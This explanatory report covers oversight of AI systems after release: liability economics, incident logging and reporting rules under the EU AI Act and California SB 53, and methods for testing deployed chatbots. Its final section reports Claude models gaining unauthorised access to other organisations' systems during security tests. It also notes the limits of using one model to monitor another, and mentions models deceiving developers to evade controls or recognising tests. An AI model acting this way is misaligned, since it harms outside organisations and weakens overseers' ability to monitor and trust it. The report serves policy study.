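# Overseeing AI systems after release: safety testing, discrimination audits, consumer protection and liability

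## Oversight after release and how it differs from approval before release

Oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) after release, which lawyers call ex post oversight, is the work that regulators, auditors, courts and injured people do once a system is in use. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a company must meet before release, such as obtaining a licence or an official approval. Medicines are the usual comparison. A drug company must present test results before a regulator lets it sell a new drug, which is ex ante regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation in New York, defines the company's liability for harm to the public once the drug is on sale as ex post regulation. The United States relies mainly on action after release to oversee the most capable AI models. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan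 (2026) calls the existing ex ante rules "anemic" and expects tort law, the general law of injuries, to govern these models until that changes.

A hypothetical case shows how oversight after release can proceed. A supermarket chain buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiters interview only the people with high scores. One spring, 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 300 of the men and 180 of the women get interviews. A woman with eleven years of shop experience is rejected within four minutes and complains to her state's civil rights agency. The agency demands the chain's records and calculates interview rates of 30% for men and 18% for women. It also hires a testing firm, which submits pairs of near-identical applications and finds that the score drops whenever an application shows a year out of work, which is more common among mothers. The agency brings a discrimination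 claim, and the chain settles, stops using the score and pays the rejected women. The software company removes employment gaps from the formula. Six months later, an outside auditor recalculates the rates on new applicants to check whether the fix has lasted. A real case can stall at any of these steps. For example, the agency might never have investigated if the applicant had not suspected the software.

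### Terms and tools

The software company in this example is the developer, which builds an AI model or system (EU law says "provider"). The supermarket chain is the deployer, which uses the system on its customers, applicants or staff. An evaluation is a structured test of how a system behaves. An audit checks a system or company against a stated standard, and is done by someone other than the people who built or run it. Enforcement is the use of legal power to make a company stop, pay or change something. A company can ignore the findings of an evaluation or audit until an agency, a court or a worried customer acts on them.

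A safety evaluation tests whether a system behaves dangerously and how often. It might measure, for example, the share of attempts in which a chatbot gave usable instructions for a weapon. The developer, a government institute or any researcher with access can start one. A discrimination audit compares how a system treats different groups. A deployer can commission an audit, and a regulator or researcher with the data can carry one out. The figures can prompt a repair or become evidence in a lawsuit.

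Consumer protection law aims to stop companies from misleading customers or injuring them unfairly. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the state attorneys general can open a case without waiting for a victim to sue. They can obtain orders and, in many cases, money. According to NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a report by a US Commerce Department agency, the FTC has also required companies to destroy algorithms built from unlawfully obtained data. Liability makes the party responsible for an injury pay for it, which compensates the victim and gives other companies a reason to take care. The injured person starts the case, which ends in damages, a settlement or nothing.

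### Shavell's four conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives economists' standard account of when to act before harm occurs and when to wait until after. It compares lawsuits with safety rules as ways to control the risk of accidents. The choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer may escape suit, and what each method costs to administer.

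A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), expresses the comparison in symbols. A company spends x on care, the probability of an accident p(x) falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care for society is the x that minimises x + p(x)h. A company that fears only lawsuits instead minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that a victim sues and y is the value of the company's assets. If q is less than 1, or if y is less than h, the company spends too little on care. A regulator can avoid this by requiring the care. But the regulator in the model cannot observe each company's h, so it sets one standard to suit the average. Companies whose accidents would cause less harm than average then spend too much on care, and those whose accidents would cause more spend too little.

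Liability has an advantage where a company understands the risks of its product better than officials do. AI developers partly meet this condition. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, expect large gaps in information and technical skill between regulators and the leading AI companies. But the companies' own knowledge is incomplete. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes both the kinds of AI risk and their probabilities as indeterminate before a system has real users. In an extension of Shavell's model, a company that underestimates its risk takes too little care even if it is certain to be sued, and a regulator who knows something the companies do not can correct the error. A government laboratory that tests models from several rival developers could plausibly have such knowledge.

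A large company can pay for most harms in hiring, lending or shopping. The supermarket chain, for example, can compensate every woman it wrongly rejected. But a catastrophe could cause damages greater than everything a company owns, and beyond that point, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, the prospect of even greater harm gives the company no more incentive to prevent it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024) proposes that courts award extra damages after smaller accidents that might easily have become disasters, and that legislators require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities grow. However, insured companies have less reason to be careful, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) finds that insurance reduces harm only where the insurer's monitoring and pricing outweigh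 that effect. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, recommends compulsory cover for catastrophic risks through a specialised insurer, which the market is unlikely to create on its own.

Liability is least suited to AI because those responsible for harm may escape being sued. Shavell had in mind pollution and health risks, where harm is hard to trace or is spread thinly over many people. With AI, some victims also do not know that software was involved. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn of the system, let alone which company built it. Rejected job applicants are in much the same position. NTIA reports that people with valid discrimination claims may not bring them because they cannot prove, or even recognise, an AI system's part in the decision. Even when victims do know, several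 companies may have contributed to the product.

Neither liability nor regulation is always cheaper to administer. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008), a later survey, cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, courts and the parties' time for every dollar that reaches a victim. But society bears that cost only when harm occurs, whereas a regulator must inspect harmless products along with dangerous ones. This matters for AI because so many systems are in use. Requiring approval for every customer-service chatbot would take a great deal of expert time and prevent rather little harm, while fully examining a handful of very capable models would be much cheaper.

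Shavell concluded that liability should mainly handle ordinary accidents and that direct regulation should handle serious hazards to health or the environment. AI products pose both kinds of risk. His comparison of liability with regulation differs slightly from a comparison of action after release with action before it, because a public agency can also act after release. An agency with the power to demand records does not need a victim who already understands what happened, so it can pursue some companies that would otherwise escape suit, but it can do little about a company that has no money left.

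### Why the two approaches work better together

In Shavell's model, the best policy is usually to combine regulation with liability. A minimum standard constrains companies that the threat of lawsuits would not deter, and that threat leads the riskiest companies to do more than the minimum. The regulator can therefore set a lower minimum than it would without liability. The exception is an industry whose companies are so poor, or so rarely sued, that liability leads none of them to exceed the minimum, so regulation alone determines how much care they take.

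Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, reached a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assumed that injurers can pay and that victims do sue, and asked what happens when a company cannot predict how much care a court will demand. Under the negligence rule they studied, a company pays only if its care fell short of the court's standard. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987), the working version of the article, write the company's expected cost as C(x) + A(x)R(x), where x is the level of precaution, C is its cost, A is the expected loss from accidents and R is the chance that the court will find the precaution inadequate.

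Extra precaution now saves the company money in two ways. It reduces accident losses, but the company counts that saving only in proportion to R, which tends to push its care below the social optimum. It also improves the company's odds in court, a private benefit that encourages more care. If the court's standard is fairly predictable, a little more care makes the company almost certain to avoid liability, so companies take too much. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the odds, so companies take too little. The 1987 paper gives car accidents as an example of the predictable case and genetic engineering, then new, as an example of the uncertain one.

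AI today looks much more like genetic engineering did then. Ramakrishnan notes that American courts have only in the last few years begun to hear the first major batch of injury suits over general-purpose models, so developers have few rulings to show what "reasonable care" means. On this argument, negligence law alone would lead developers to take too little care, and a regulatory minimum would correct part of the shortfall. Kolstad and colleagues also found that the minimum should be lower than a regulator would choose if there were no liability. Their proof had a gap, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) closed with one mild additional assumption. American law subjects both new medicines and toxic waste to rules in advance and liability afterwards, a practice that predates the theory.

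### Arguments for waiting, and against relying on it

The best argument for acting after release is that real use produces evidence nobody can get beforehand. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, explain that risk depends on how systems interact with people and institutions, and that adding a tool to a model can extend its abilities unpredictably. If many employers screen CVs with the same few systems, for instance, one bias can disadvantage the same applicant at many companies, which no test of a single product before sale would show. Weil applies the same reasoning to courts. A jury that sets damages knows how the system failed, whereas a regulator who writes a rule in advance must estimate the danger with less information.

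Trout connects the drawback of waiting until after release to the Collingridge dilemma: a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown, and hard to change once they are known. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that lawsuits can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most viable claims settle before then and so create no precedent.

Supporters of liability also argue that it leaves more room for new products. Companies can release a product without permission, and in Weil's view the prospect of paying for harm discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits. That assumes courts get most cases right. Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, show that when courts make errors, the unpredictability deters companies from entering a market. Clear safety standards can then encourage new products,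 especially if compliance reduces or removes liability, but somebody has to write those standards. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, raises a related worry in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, where he argues that judges without technical training could steer AI development in unintended ways. Frazier used this argument to support a federal ban on state AI rules. Weil (2025) replied in *The Case for AI Liability* that such a ban would replace the accountability now emerging with a vacuum.

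Irreversible harm is the hardest problem for oversight that acts only after release. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* shows that when money can only partly compensate for a harm, as with death or serious injury, negligence law alone is inefficient and combining it with safety rules may be best. Weil's extra damages for near-disasters are meant to address even the largest risks before they cause harm. They depend on a smaller accident happening first, as Weil concedes, so a company confident that none will happen has little reason to fear them. The case for some control before release is strong for harms of this size. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes government approval at set stages of development, goes further, arguing that AI's harms are too hard to foresee for liability to make companies account for them.

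Harm spread across many people is also hard to remedy after release. Kaminski, in *The Developing Law of AI*, observes that AI harms tend to be systemic and hard to trace to a cause, and may consist of a raised risk of future injury. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) compares them to harms to public health. A voter who has read fabricated news has no injury for which a court can calculate damages. Weil accepts that liability cannot deal with election interference and would leave it to other policy tools. Public agencies can pursue some widely spread harms, such as a false claim that cost a million customers two dollars each, because they can add the losses together.

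Some victims never learn that a system was used, and the remedy for this is largely disclosure. Twenty-three attorneys general told NTIA that disclosure about high-risk systems would let people decide which systems are fair. A duty to tell applicants about a scoring tool, or to keep its records, applies before anyone is harmed, so oversight after release works better when a few such rules are already in place.

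Those rules also matter because a developer that investigates a danger creates documents that a future plaintiff can use, so the threat of lawsuits may discourage the investigation. Ramakrishnan regards this reason as the most disturbing. Society depends on developers to discover these dangers, and Ramakrishnan concludes that liability on its own is "in certain respects perverse". Weil expects the opposite effect from strict liability, under which a company pays even if it took every reasonable care, because such a company would gain from any new safety technique it discovered. The two predictions concern somewhat different research, since a company might well look for fixes while avoiding a written record of how bad the problem is. Ramakrishnan proposes having government or neutral experts check that developers are investigating properly, which they can do before anyone is injured.

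### Release is not one moment

No single date separates "before release" from "after release" for a modern AI product. Its developer trains a model, adjusts it with further training, releases it in stages and keeps updating it. Other companies then build on it. Stein and colleagues distinguish the model developer from the host, which runs the model on its computers, and the application developer, which builds what the user sees. OpenAI fills all three roles for ChatGPT, but different companies can fill them. Microsoft has hosted Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, and the language-teaching company Duolingo built a product on OpenAI's GPT-4. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter a copy that the developer never sees.

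A change can therefore restart duties that a company thought it had met. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has such a rule for "high-risk" systems, which include software for screening job applicants. A developer must repeat its pre-sale assessment if it later changes the system in a way that the assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. The duty can also move to another company. If a supermarket chain sets a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the chatbot now has a high-risk purpose, and the Act treats the chain as its provider, with a provider's obligations. The Act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. American discrimination law has no comparable threshold, because it applies to each hiring decision, whichever version of the software produced the score.

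Investigators therefore need to establish early which version of a system was running on the day of the harm, what settings it used and what other software it was connected to. If the developer has updated the software twice between the woman's complaint in spring and the testing firm's paired applications, the results may not apply to the version that scored her.

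## Detecting and reporting harm from systems in use

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Someone has to notice the event before anyone can test the system or bring a case, and the person who notices it often cannot explain it. In a well-run company, the system logs what it does, other software searches the logs for signs of trouble, and customers and staff send in complaints. Reviewers then separate real problems from false alarms (triage). If an event looks serious, the company checks whether the law requires a report, files one if so, and investigates.

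### Keeping logs

A chatbot's log might hold each message and answer, the time, the model version and its settings. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks by operating other software, investigators also need a record of the actions it took and any change in its permissions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) adds organisational records, such as those showing who approved a change and which safeguards the company had at the time. In the supermarket case, both kinds of record would show which formula scored the rejected applicant and whether anyone at the software company knew that the formula penalised career gaps.

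Often no single company holds all of this information. The supermarket knows whom it interviewed, the software company knows the formula, and a cloud company may run the computers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports on three workshops that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held with about 200 outside experts and officials from more than ten federal agencies. Participants had trouble collecting logs from systems that run across many machines, and they could not see what outside applications did with their data. Employers also did not know which AI services their staff used on personal accounts.

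Detailed logs also threaten privacy. Rao and colleagues point out that timestamps and a record of activities can identify a user even without a name, and that a developer's promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing logs. A company that deletes conversations quickly protects its users' privacy but destroys evidence that one of them may later need. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months.

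### Automated flagging and rare harms

Large developers search their logs in layers because serious harm is rare. Sidhu and colleagues describe fast classifiers (programs that sort text into categories) that screen messages and answers in real time. Slower, more thorough classifiers then examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and developers periodically review the combined logs for patterns that both missed.

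Suppose a chatbot handles 10 million conversations, of which 100 are harmful. A detector catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore flags 99 harmful conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alert in 1,000 is correct. At two minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take more than 3,300 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work.

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Let b be the share of conversations that are harmful (the base rate), s the share of harmful ones that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The proportion of alerts that are real is sb / (sb + f(1 − b)). In the example, b is 0.00001 and the proportion is about 0.1%. If s rose to 100%, the detector would catch one more case, but the proportion would barely change. For half the alerts to be real, f would have to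 fall from 1% to about 0.001%.

A second detector helps a great deal if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If it were equally accurate and checked the first detector's alerts, it would still flag 98 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones, so one alert in eleven would be real. In practice the mistakes overlap. A user writing a crime novel may set off both detectors, and a harmful conversation in slang may get past both.

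The company also cannot easily find out what its detector misses. In the example, one harmful conversation remains among the 9.9 million that the detector did not flag, and a random sample small enough for people to review would almost certainly miss it. The 99% figure therefore has to come from test conversations, which may differ from what real users write.

Some harms can't be detected from any single conversation or decision. Each of the supermarket's rejections looks normal on its own, and the problem appears only when someone compares interview rates for men and women. A company won't find it by searching its logs for offensive or dangerous text.

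### Who notices harm

A company's own monitoring has the widest coverage because it includes every use of the system. It can also pick up near misses, and staff can switch off a faulty feature within minutes. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which automated monitors caught most production incidents and people reported the other 38.3%. But many such incidents are technical faults, which software can detect more easily than a person's distress or lost income. The company also decides what to look for and whom to tell. One workshop participant asked Rao and colleagues how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when there are "many compliance failures".

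Sidhu and colleagues also compared the published safety policies of eleven AI developers. Six explicitly described a channel for reporting problems, and six described monitoring the system's outputs. Only two, Microsoft and NVIDIA, described ways to trace what happens to a model or its output in other companies' products. The companies may do much that their policies omit, but outsiders have little other evidence of what they do.

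Users can report what happens outside the software, such as an injury or a refused loan. Their complaints also reduce the base-rate problem, because a person who complains suspects that something went wrong. If 50 complaints in 1,000 are justified, a reviewer finds one real case in every 20 complaints, rather than one in every 1,000. But some harm goes unreported. Rao and colleagues report that people ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy, and that those who find reporting burdensome, or don't know they can report, send nothing. New York City relied on complaints to enforce its law on hiring software and received hardly any.

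Outside researchers can look for harm without waiting for a victim by submitting paired applications, as the testing firm did in the supermarket case. But they lack access, and sometimes a place to send their results. Eight of the eleven developers in Sidhu and colleagues' comparison explicitly offer bug bounties (payments for reporting flaws), but many of these programmes are mainly for security weaknesses. Participants in the NIST workshops did not know where to report a model's bad behaviour as opposed to a security hole, and Rao and colleagues found no central body that receives such reports.

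Public databases collect cases from the press and from volunteers. The best known are the AI Incident Database, the AI Incidents Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and a repository called AIAAIC. They are open to anyone and do not rely on companies to report their own failures, which makes them useful for spotting the same failure at several companies. However, they depend on journalists, who are more likely to cover a fatal crash than a thousand wrongly refused loans, and whose articles rarely give the model version or settings that an investigator needs.

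A regulator often does best to start with a complaint and then check the company's log. A press report can also be a starting point, but neither a complaint nor a press report can show how often the fault occurs.

### Triage and the decision to report

The reviewer first asks whether the event happened, whether the AI system contributed to it and whether people are still in danger. A chatbot that gives one user instructions for self-harm may be giving them to others, so that case takes priority over a larger number of minor errors. Companies have no common scale for severity, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and one company may rate an incident critical that another would rate moderate. Some companies have no response plan, and a NIST workshop participant said it was unclear what to do with the information once a monitor detects an anomaly.

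The company then compares the event with the legal definitions. The AI Act uses the term "serious incident" for a malfunction or other event that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

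California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires developers of frontier models, meaning those trained with very large amounts of computing power, to report "critical safety incidents". The term covers death or injury that results from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Even if no one is injured, a developer must report a model that deceives it to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act once had its own thresholds, including 100 deaths or serious injuries, but Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition.

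These definitions hardly overlap. The supermarket's scoring tool could cause a serious incident under EU law, because discrimination breaches a fundamental right, but the same incident would not have to be reported under the California or New York law. A model that deceives its developer but harms nobody may be reportable in California, while the EU definition requires harm that has already occurred. If a driverless car stops an inch from a pedestrian, none of these laws requires a report, and neither does the US crash-reporting order.

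Whether companies should have to report near misses is disputed. Other high-risk industries collect them systematically because they reveal a hazard before it kills someone, and Sidhu and colleagues cite researchers at Georgetown University who want compulsory reports of all AI incidents and near misses. But officials would have to read far more reports, most of them trivial, and because serious hazards would be rare among them, many of the reports they flagged could be false alarms. Requiring reports of serious harm while keeping near-miss reports voluntary would avoid some of that work, though companies have little incentive to send the voluntary ones.

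### Reporting duties compared

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first issued the crash-reporting order in 2021. The order requires named manufacturers and operators of driverless cars and of cars with advanced driver assistance to report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so they do not have to decide whether the software was to blame. *Article 73* of the AI Act, by contrast, requires a provider to report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or the reasonable likelihood of one. The report is due no later than 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

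| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Publicity | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No duty to publish | No practical effect until high-risk rules begin in December 2027 |
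| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident involving a frontier model | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases | Individual reports confidential; anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office | Takes effect in January 2027 |
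| NHTSA crash order | Crash with the system in use in the previous 30 seconds | 5 days for severe crashes; monthly for lesser driverless ones | NHTSA | NHTSA publishes the data, with some details withheld | Issued 2021, last major change June 2025 |

The public can read the crash reports, and NHTSA has used them to open investigations, some of which ended in recalls. The other three regimes have not yet published anything similar. California's first summary is due in 2027, and it will combine incidents so that readers can't tell which company had them.

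Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a post-market monitoring system, which collects and reviews data on how the product performs throughout its life. The duty is continuous, with no trigger or deadline, and applies before there is anything to report. The provider must describe the monitoring system in a plan that forms part of the product's technical documentation. Authorities can inspect the plan, but the public does not see it.

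### The EU timetable after the Digital Omnibus

Most duties for high-risk systems were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, postponed them. It took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and exam marking, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.

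Articles 72 and 73 were not postponed, so on paper they have applied since August 2026. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the article that defines those systems was postponed, so they probably bind no one until that definition takes effect. No court has confirmed this, and a cautious provider might prepare reports earlier. Under a related duty in force since August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those that the Act says pose "systemic risk", must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

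Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after 2027. The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems already on the market unless their design changes significantly. If one copy was sold before the deadline, later copies of the same model are exempt too. The provider of a hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore still be selling it in 2030 with no duty to monitor it or report incidents. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid major redesigns, including some that would make their systems fairer or safer.

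Lawmakers defended the delay by saying that technical standards were late and that many countries had not set up the authorities to enforce the rules. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time. A report is of little use if no authority is ready to read it, but the delay helps only if the missing standards, authorities and guidance arrive. The European Commission's guidance on Article 73 was due in August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, and the Future of Privacy Forum's timeline, which runs to late May 2026, still lists no final version. Guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first companies need it.

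### Following up a report

Under Article 73, a provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. This rule protects evidence, since an investigator needs the version that caused the incident to replay it, but it can conflict with the need for a quick repair. A provider can usually do both by saving a complete copy of the faulty version, informing the authority and then fixing the version in use.

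The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures, such as recalling or withdrawing the product. It must also tell the Commission about every serious incident immediately, even if it has taken no action. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must inform the national bodies that protect them, such as an equality commission. In the supermarket case, that would alert officials who know discrimination law but might otherwise never have heard of the scoring tool.

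Poorly designed forms can undermine incident reporting. Sidhu and colleagues note that the Commission's form has a field for an incident's end date but doesn't define the term, so one provider might enter the day it repaired the software and another the day the harm stopped. They recommend that companies mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and that the authority assign each incident a number when it receives the first report, to be used on all later ones. Without a shared number, the preliminary, follow-up and final reports on one incident can look like reports on three.

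### The study of 480 incidents

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, published in May 2026, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz tried to measure how well monitoring works. They began with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database and kept 480 from 2020 to 2026, after removing scams, deliberate misuse and other cases that did not fit. They checked each case against the AI Act, the EU's data protection law and NIST's voluntary framework for managing AI risk. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases revealed 456 of the incidents (95%). In 77.1% of all cases, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires, and classed these as "non-compliant".

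That label is too strong. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems had not begun when the study appeared, so no company could have breached them. Many of the systems would also fall outside the high-risk class or outside the EU. The evidence came from the database's own fields and an automated search of public reports for words connected with monitoring. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has no particular reason to describe the software company's monitoring plan. Mumtaz and colleagues treated a similar lack of information differently under data protection law, classing 92.2% of the 219 relevant cases as having insufficient evidence. "Insufficient evidence" would also have suited many of the Article 72 cases.

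Another weakness of the 95% figure, which Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge, is that a fault may never reach a public database if the company finds it and repairs it quietly. Suppose companies discover 9,000 of 10,000 incidents and outsiders discover the other 1,000. If 24 of the companies' discoveries and 456 of the outsiders' become public, outsiders will account for 95% of the cases in the database, even though companies found 90% of all incidents. The study is therefore good evidence about how incidents become public but weak evidence about who usually finds them first.

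Mumtaz and colleagues rated 21 of the 24 incidents that companies found themselves (87.5%) as at least partly compliant with Article 72, against about 24 of the other 456 (5.3%). But one of their two criteria for compliance was how the incident was detected. An incident found by internal monitoring therefore counted as evidence of internal monitoring, so part of the gap comes from the method. Their statistical test shows that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't correct for this circularity. Companies with good monitoring may also be better run in general. There is very little support for the projection that compliance could rise from below 10% to above 85% if everyone monitored like those 24 companies.

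Mumtaz and colleagues found signs that a company had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, usually after the harm was public. This result is less exposed to the objections above, because journalists tend to report when a company pulls a product. Outside pressure can evidently get a product changed. To learn whether internal monitoring would have done so sooner, researchers would need the companies' own records, including those of incidents that never made the news.

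### Why incident counts do not give a rate

The number of reported incidents can rise without AI becoming more dangerous. The number of reports is roughly N × h × d × r, where N is the number of uses, h the chance that a use causes harm, d the chance that someone detects the harm and r the chance that they report it. Only h measures danger. If reports double in a year while use triples, and d and r stay the same, the risk per use has fallen by a third. If a new law doubles r and nothing else changes, reports double even though the risk per use is the same.

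Under-reporting affects d and r, and it probably varies between companies. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that companies lack incentives to report and gain from keeping unflattering information private. A company that looks harder for harm will also find more of it. NHTSA warns that its crash data has this problem, because a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of crashes that its competitors never hear about. An official who ranks companies by their number of reports may penalise the company with the best monitoring.

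The number of incidents recorded also depends on how an incident is defined. The AI Incident Database includes alleged harm and near misses, whereas the OECD's definition requires actual harm, so the same event can appear in one collection and not in another. Sidhu and colleagues note that no single classification scheme has been applied to the whole AI Incident Database, so even a comparison of categories within it may rest on a partial sample.

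It is also unclear what counts as one incident. If a hiring tool wrongly rejects 5,000 women at 40 companies, a database might record one faulty product, 40 faulty deployments or 5,000 injuries. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with when to count a recurring fault as new. Even an event as definite as a car crash can produce duplicate reports. The manufacturer and the operator may each report the same collision to NHTSA and later send updates, so analysts must match the reports before counting crashes.

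Incident data usually lack a figure for how much the system was used. Developers seldom publish how many conversations or decisions their systems handle in a form that researchers can match to incidents. Even NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many miles they drive with the system on, so 50 crashes could be a good record or a terrible one. To calculate an incident rate, a regulator has to ask for both the number of incidents and the amount of use, broken down by product version and covering the same period.

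## Testing the safety of a system already in use

A regulator that cannot get both incident counts and usage figures can estimate a system's failure rate by testing it. Suppose a pharmacy chain's chatbot, built on another company's model, tells a customer that two medicines are safe to take together, and the customer ends up in hospital. The regulator knows of one dangerous answer and needs to estimate how many more to expect.

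### From one complaint to a failure rate

The tester first defines the harm precisely enough that two people reading the same answer would agree on whether it counts. "Unsafe medical advice" is too vague. "Tells the user that two medicines can be combined when the official product information forbids it" works better, because a pharmacist can check each answer against a document. The tester must also choose the denominator for the rate of harm, which here is the number of questions about combining medicines rather than the number of all conversations.

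Next, the tester specifies the version of the chatbot to test, along with the pharmacy's standing instructions to it, any drug database it consults and any filters on its output. The tester needs the version that answered the customer to explain the accident, and the current version to tell whether other customers are in danger now.

Once the tester has access, the test questions should come from real use. Customers misspell drug names, mention a third medicine halfway through and argue when they dislike an answer. Experts seldom include any of this when they write test questions. The best source is a random sample from the chatbot's logs, with names removed. The tester should also write questions close to the one that led to the accident, but report those results separately. The tester can use the random sample to estimate how often customers get a dangerous answer, and the targeted questions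 to help find what triggers one.

The tester asks each question several times, because a chatbot can give different answers to the same question. Graders mark the answers without knowing which version produced them. If software does the grading, pharmacists should also mark a sample of the answers to find out how many failures the software misses.

Suppose the tester draws 2,000 different questions, asks the chatbot each one once, and gets 12 dangerous answers. The estimated rate is 0.6%, but another sample would give a slightly different figure, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3% to 1%. If customers ask 500,000 such questions a year, the chatbot could give about 1,700 to 5,200 dangerous answers a year.

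After the developer updates the model, the tester repeats the test with new questions, since the developer may have trained the model on the old ones. Suppose the second sample of 2,000 contains four failures, down from 12 in the first. Even if the update had changed nothing, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in 13, so the regulator would need a larger sample before accepting that the update worked.

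### What each level of access allows

How much an evaluator can conclude depends on what the company allows them to see. A developer interface, usually called an API, lets other software send requests to a model.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What the results can support | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Use the product as a customer does | The product can fail in this way with its filters on | Often the exact version, and the cause |
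| Developer interface | Send thousands of automated questions to a chosen version | A failure rate for those questions | The effect of the deployer's instructions and filters, and what real users ask |
| Logs | Search and sample real conversations | How often the failure appeared in recorded use | Harm outside the conversation, and anything missing from the logs |
| Internal documents | Read the company's tests, risk assessments and decisions | What the company knew, and whether its reasoning holds up | Whether the documents are complete and accurate |
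| Model internals | Read the model's raw reasoning, measure its internal activity or alter it | Likely causes, and signs that the model recognises a test | How often real users meet the failure |

Evaluators with deeper access still need the simpler kinds. An evaluator who can examine the numbers inside the pharmacy's model but has no logs may discover why it confuses two drugs without learning how many customers asked about them.

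Logs come closest to showing what a system did, provided that investigators search the right ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet. The fourth came to light after staff gathering records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found a set of transcripts with internet access that the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts, using software to flag 9.2 million for Claude to review, and found no other case as serious. Using Claude made a search of that size possible, but a Claude model may overlook conduct that another Claude model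 had treated as acceptable.

A model's raw reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it generates while working towards an answer. Companies often keep this text from the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. In the pharmacy case, the raw reasoning might show that the model misread a drug name. This would only be a clue, because the text does not always reflect what determined the answer.

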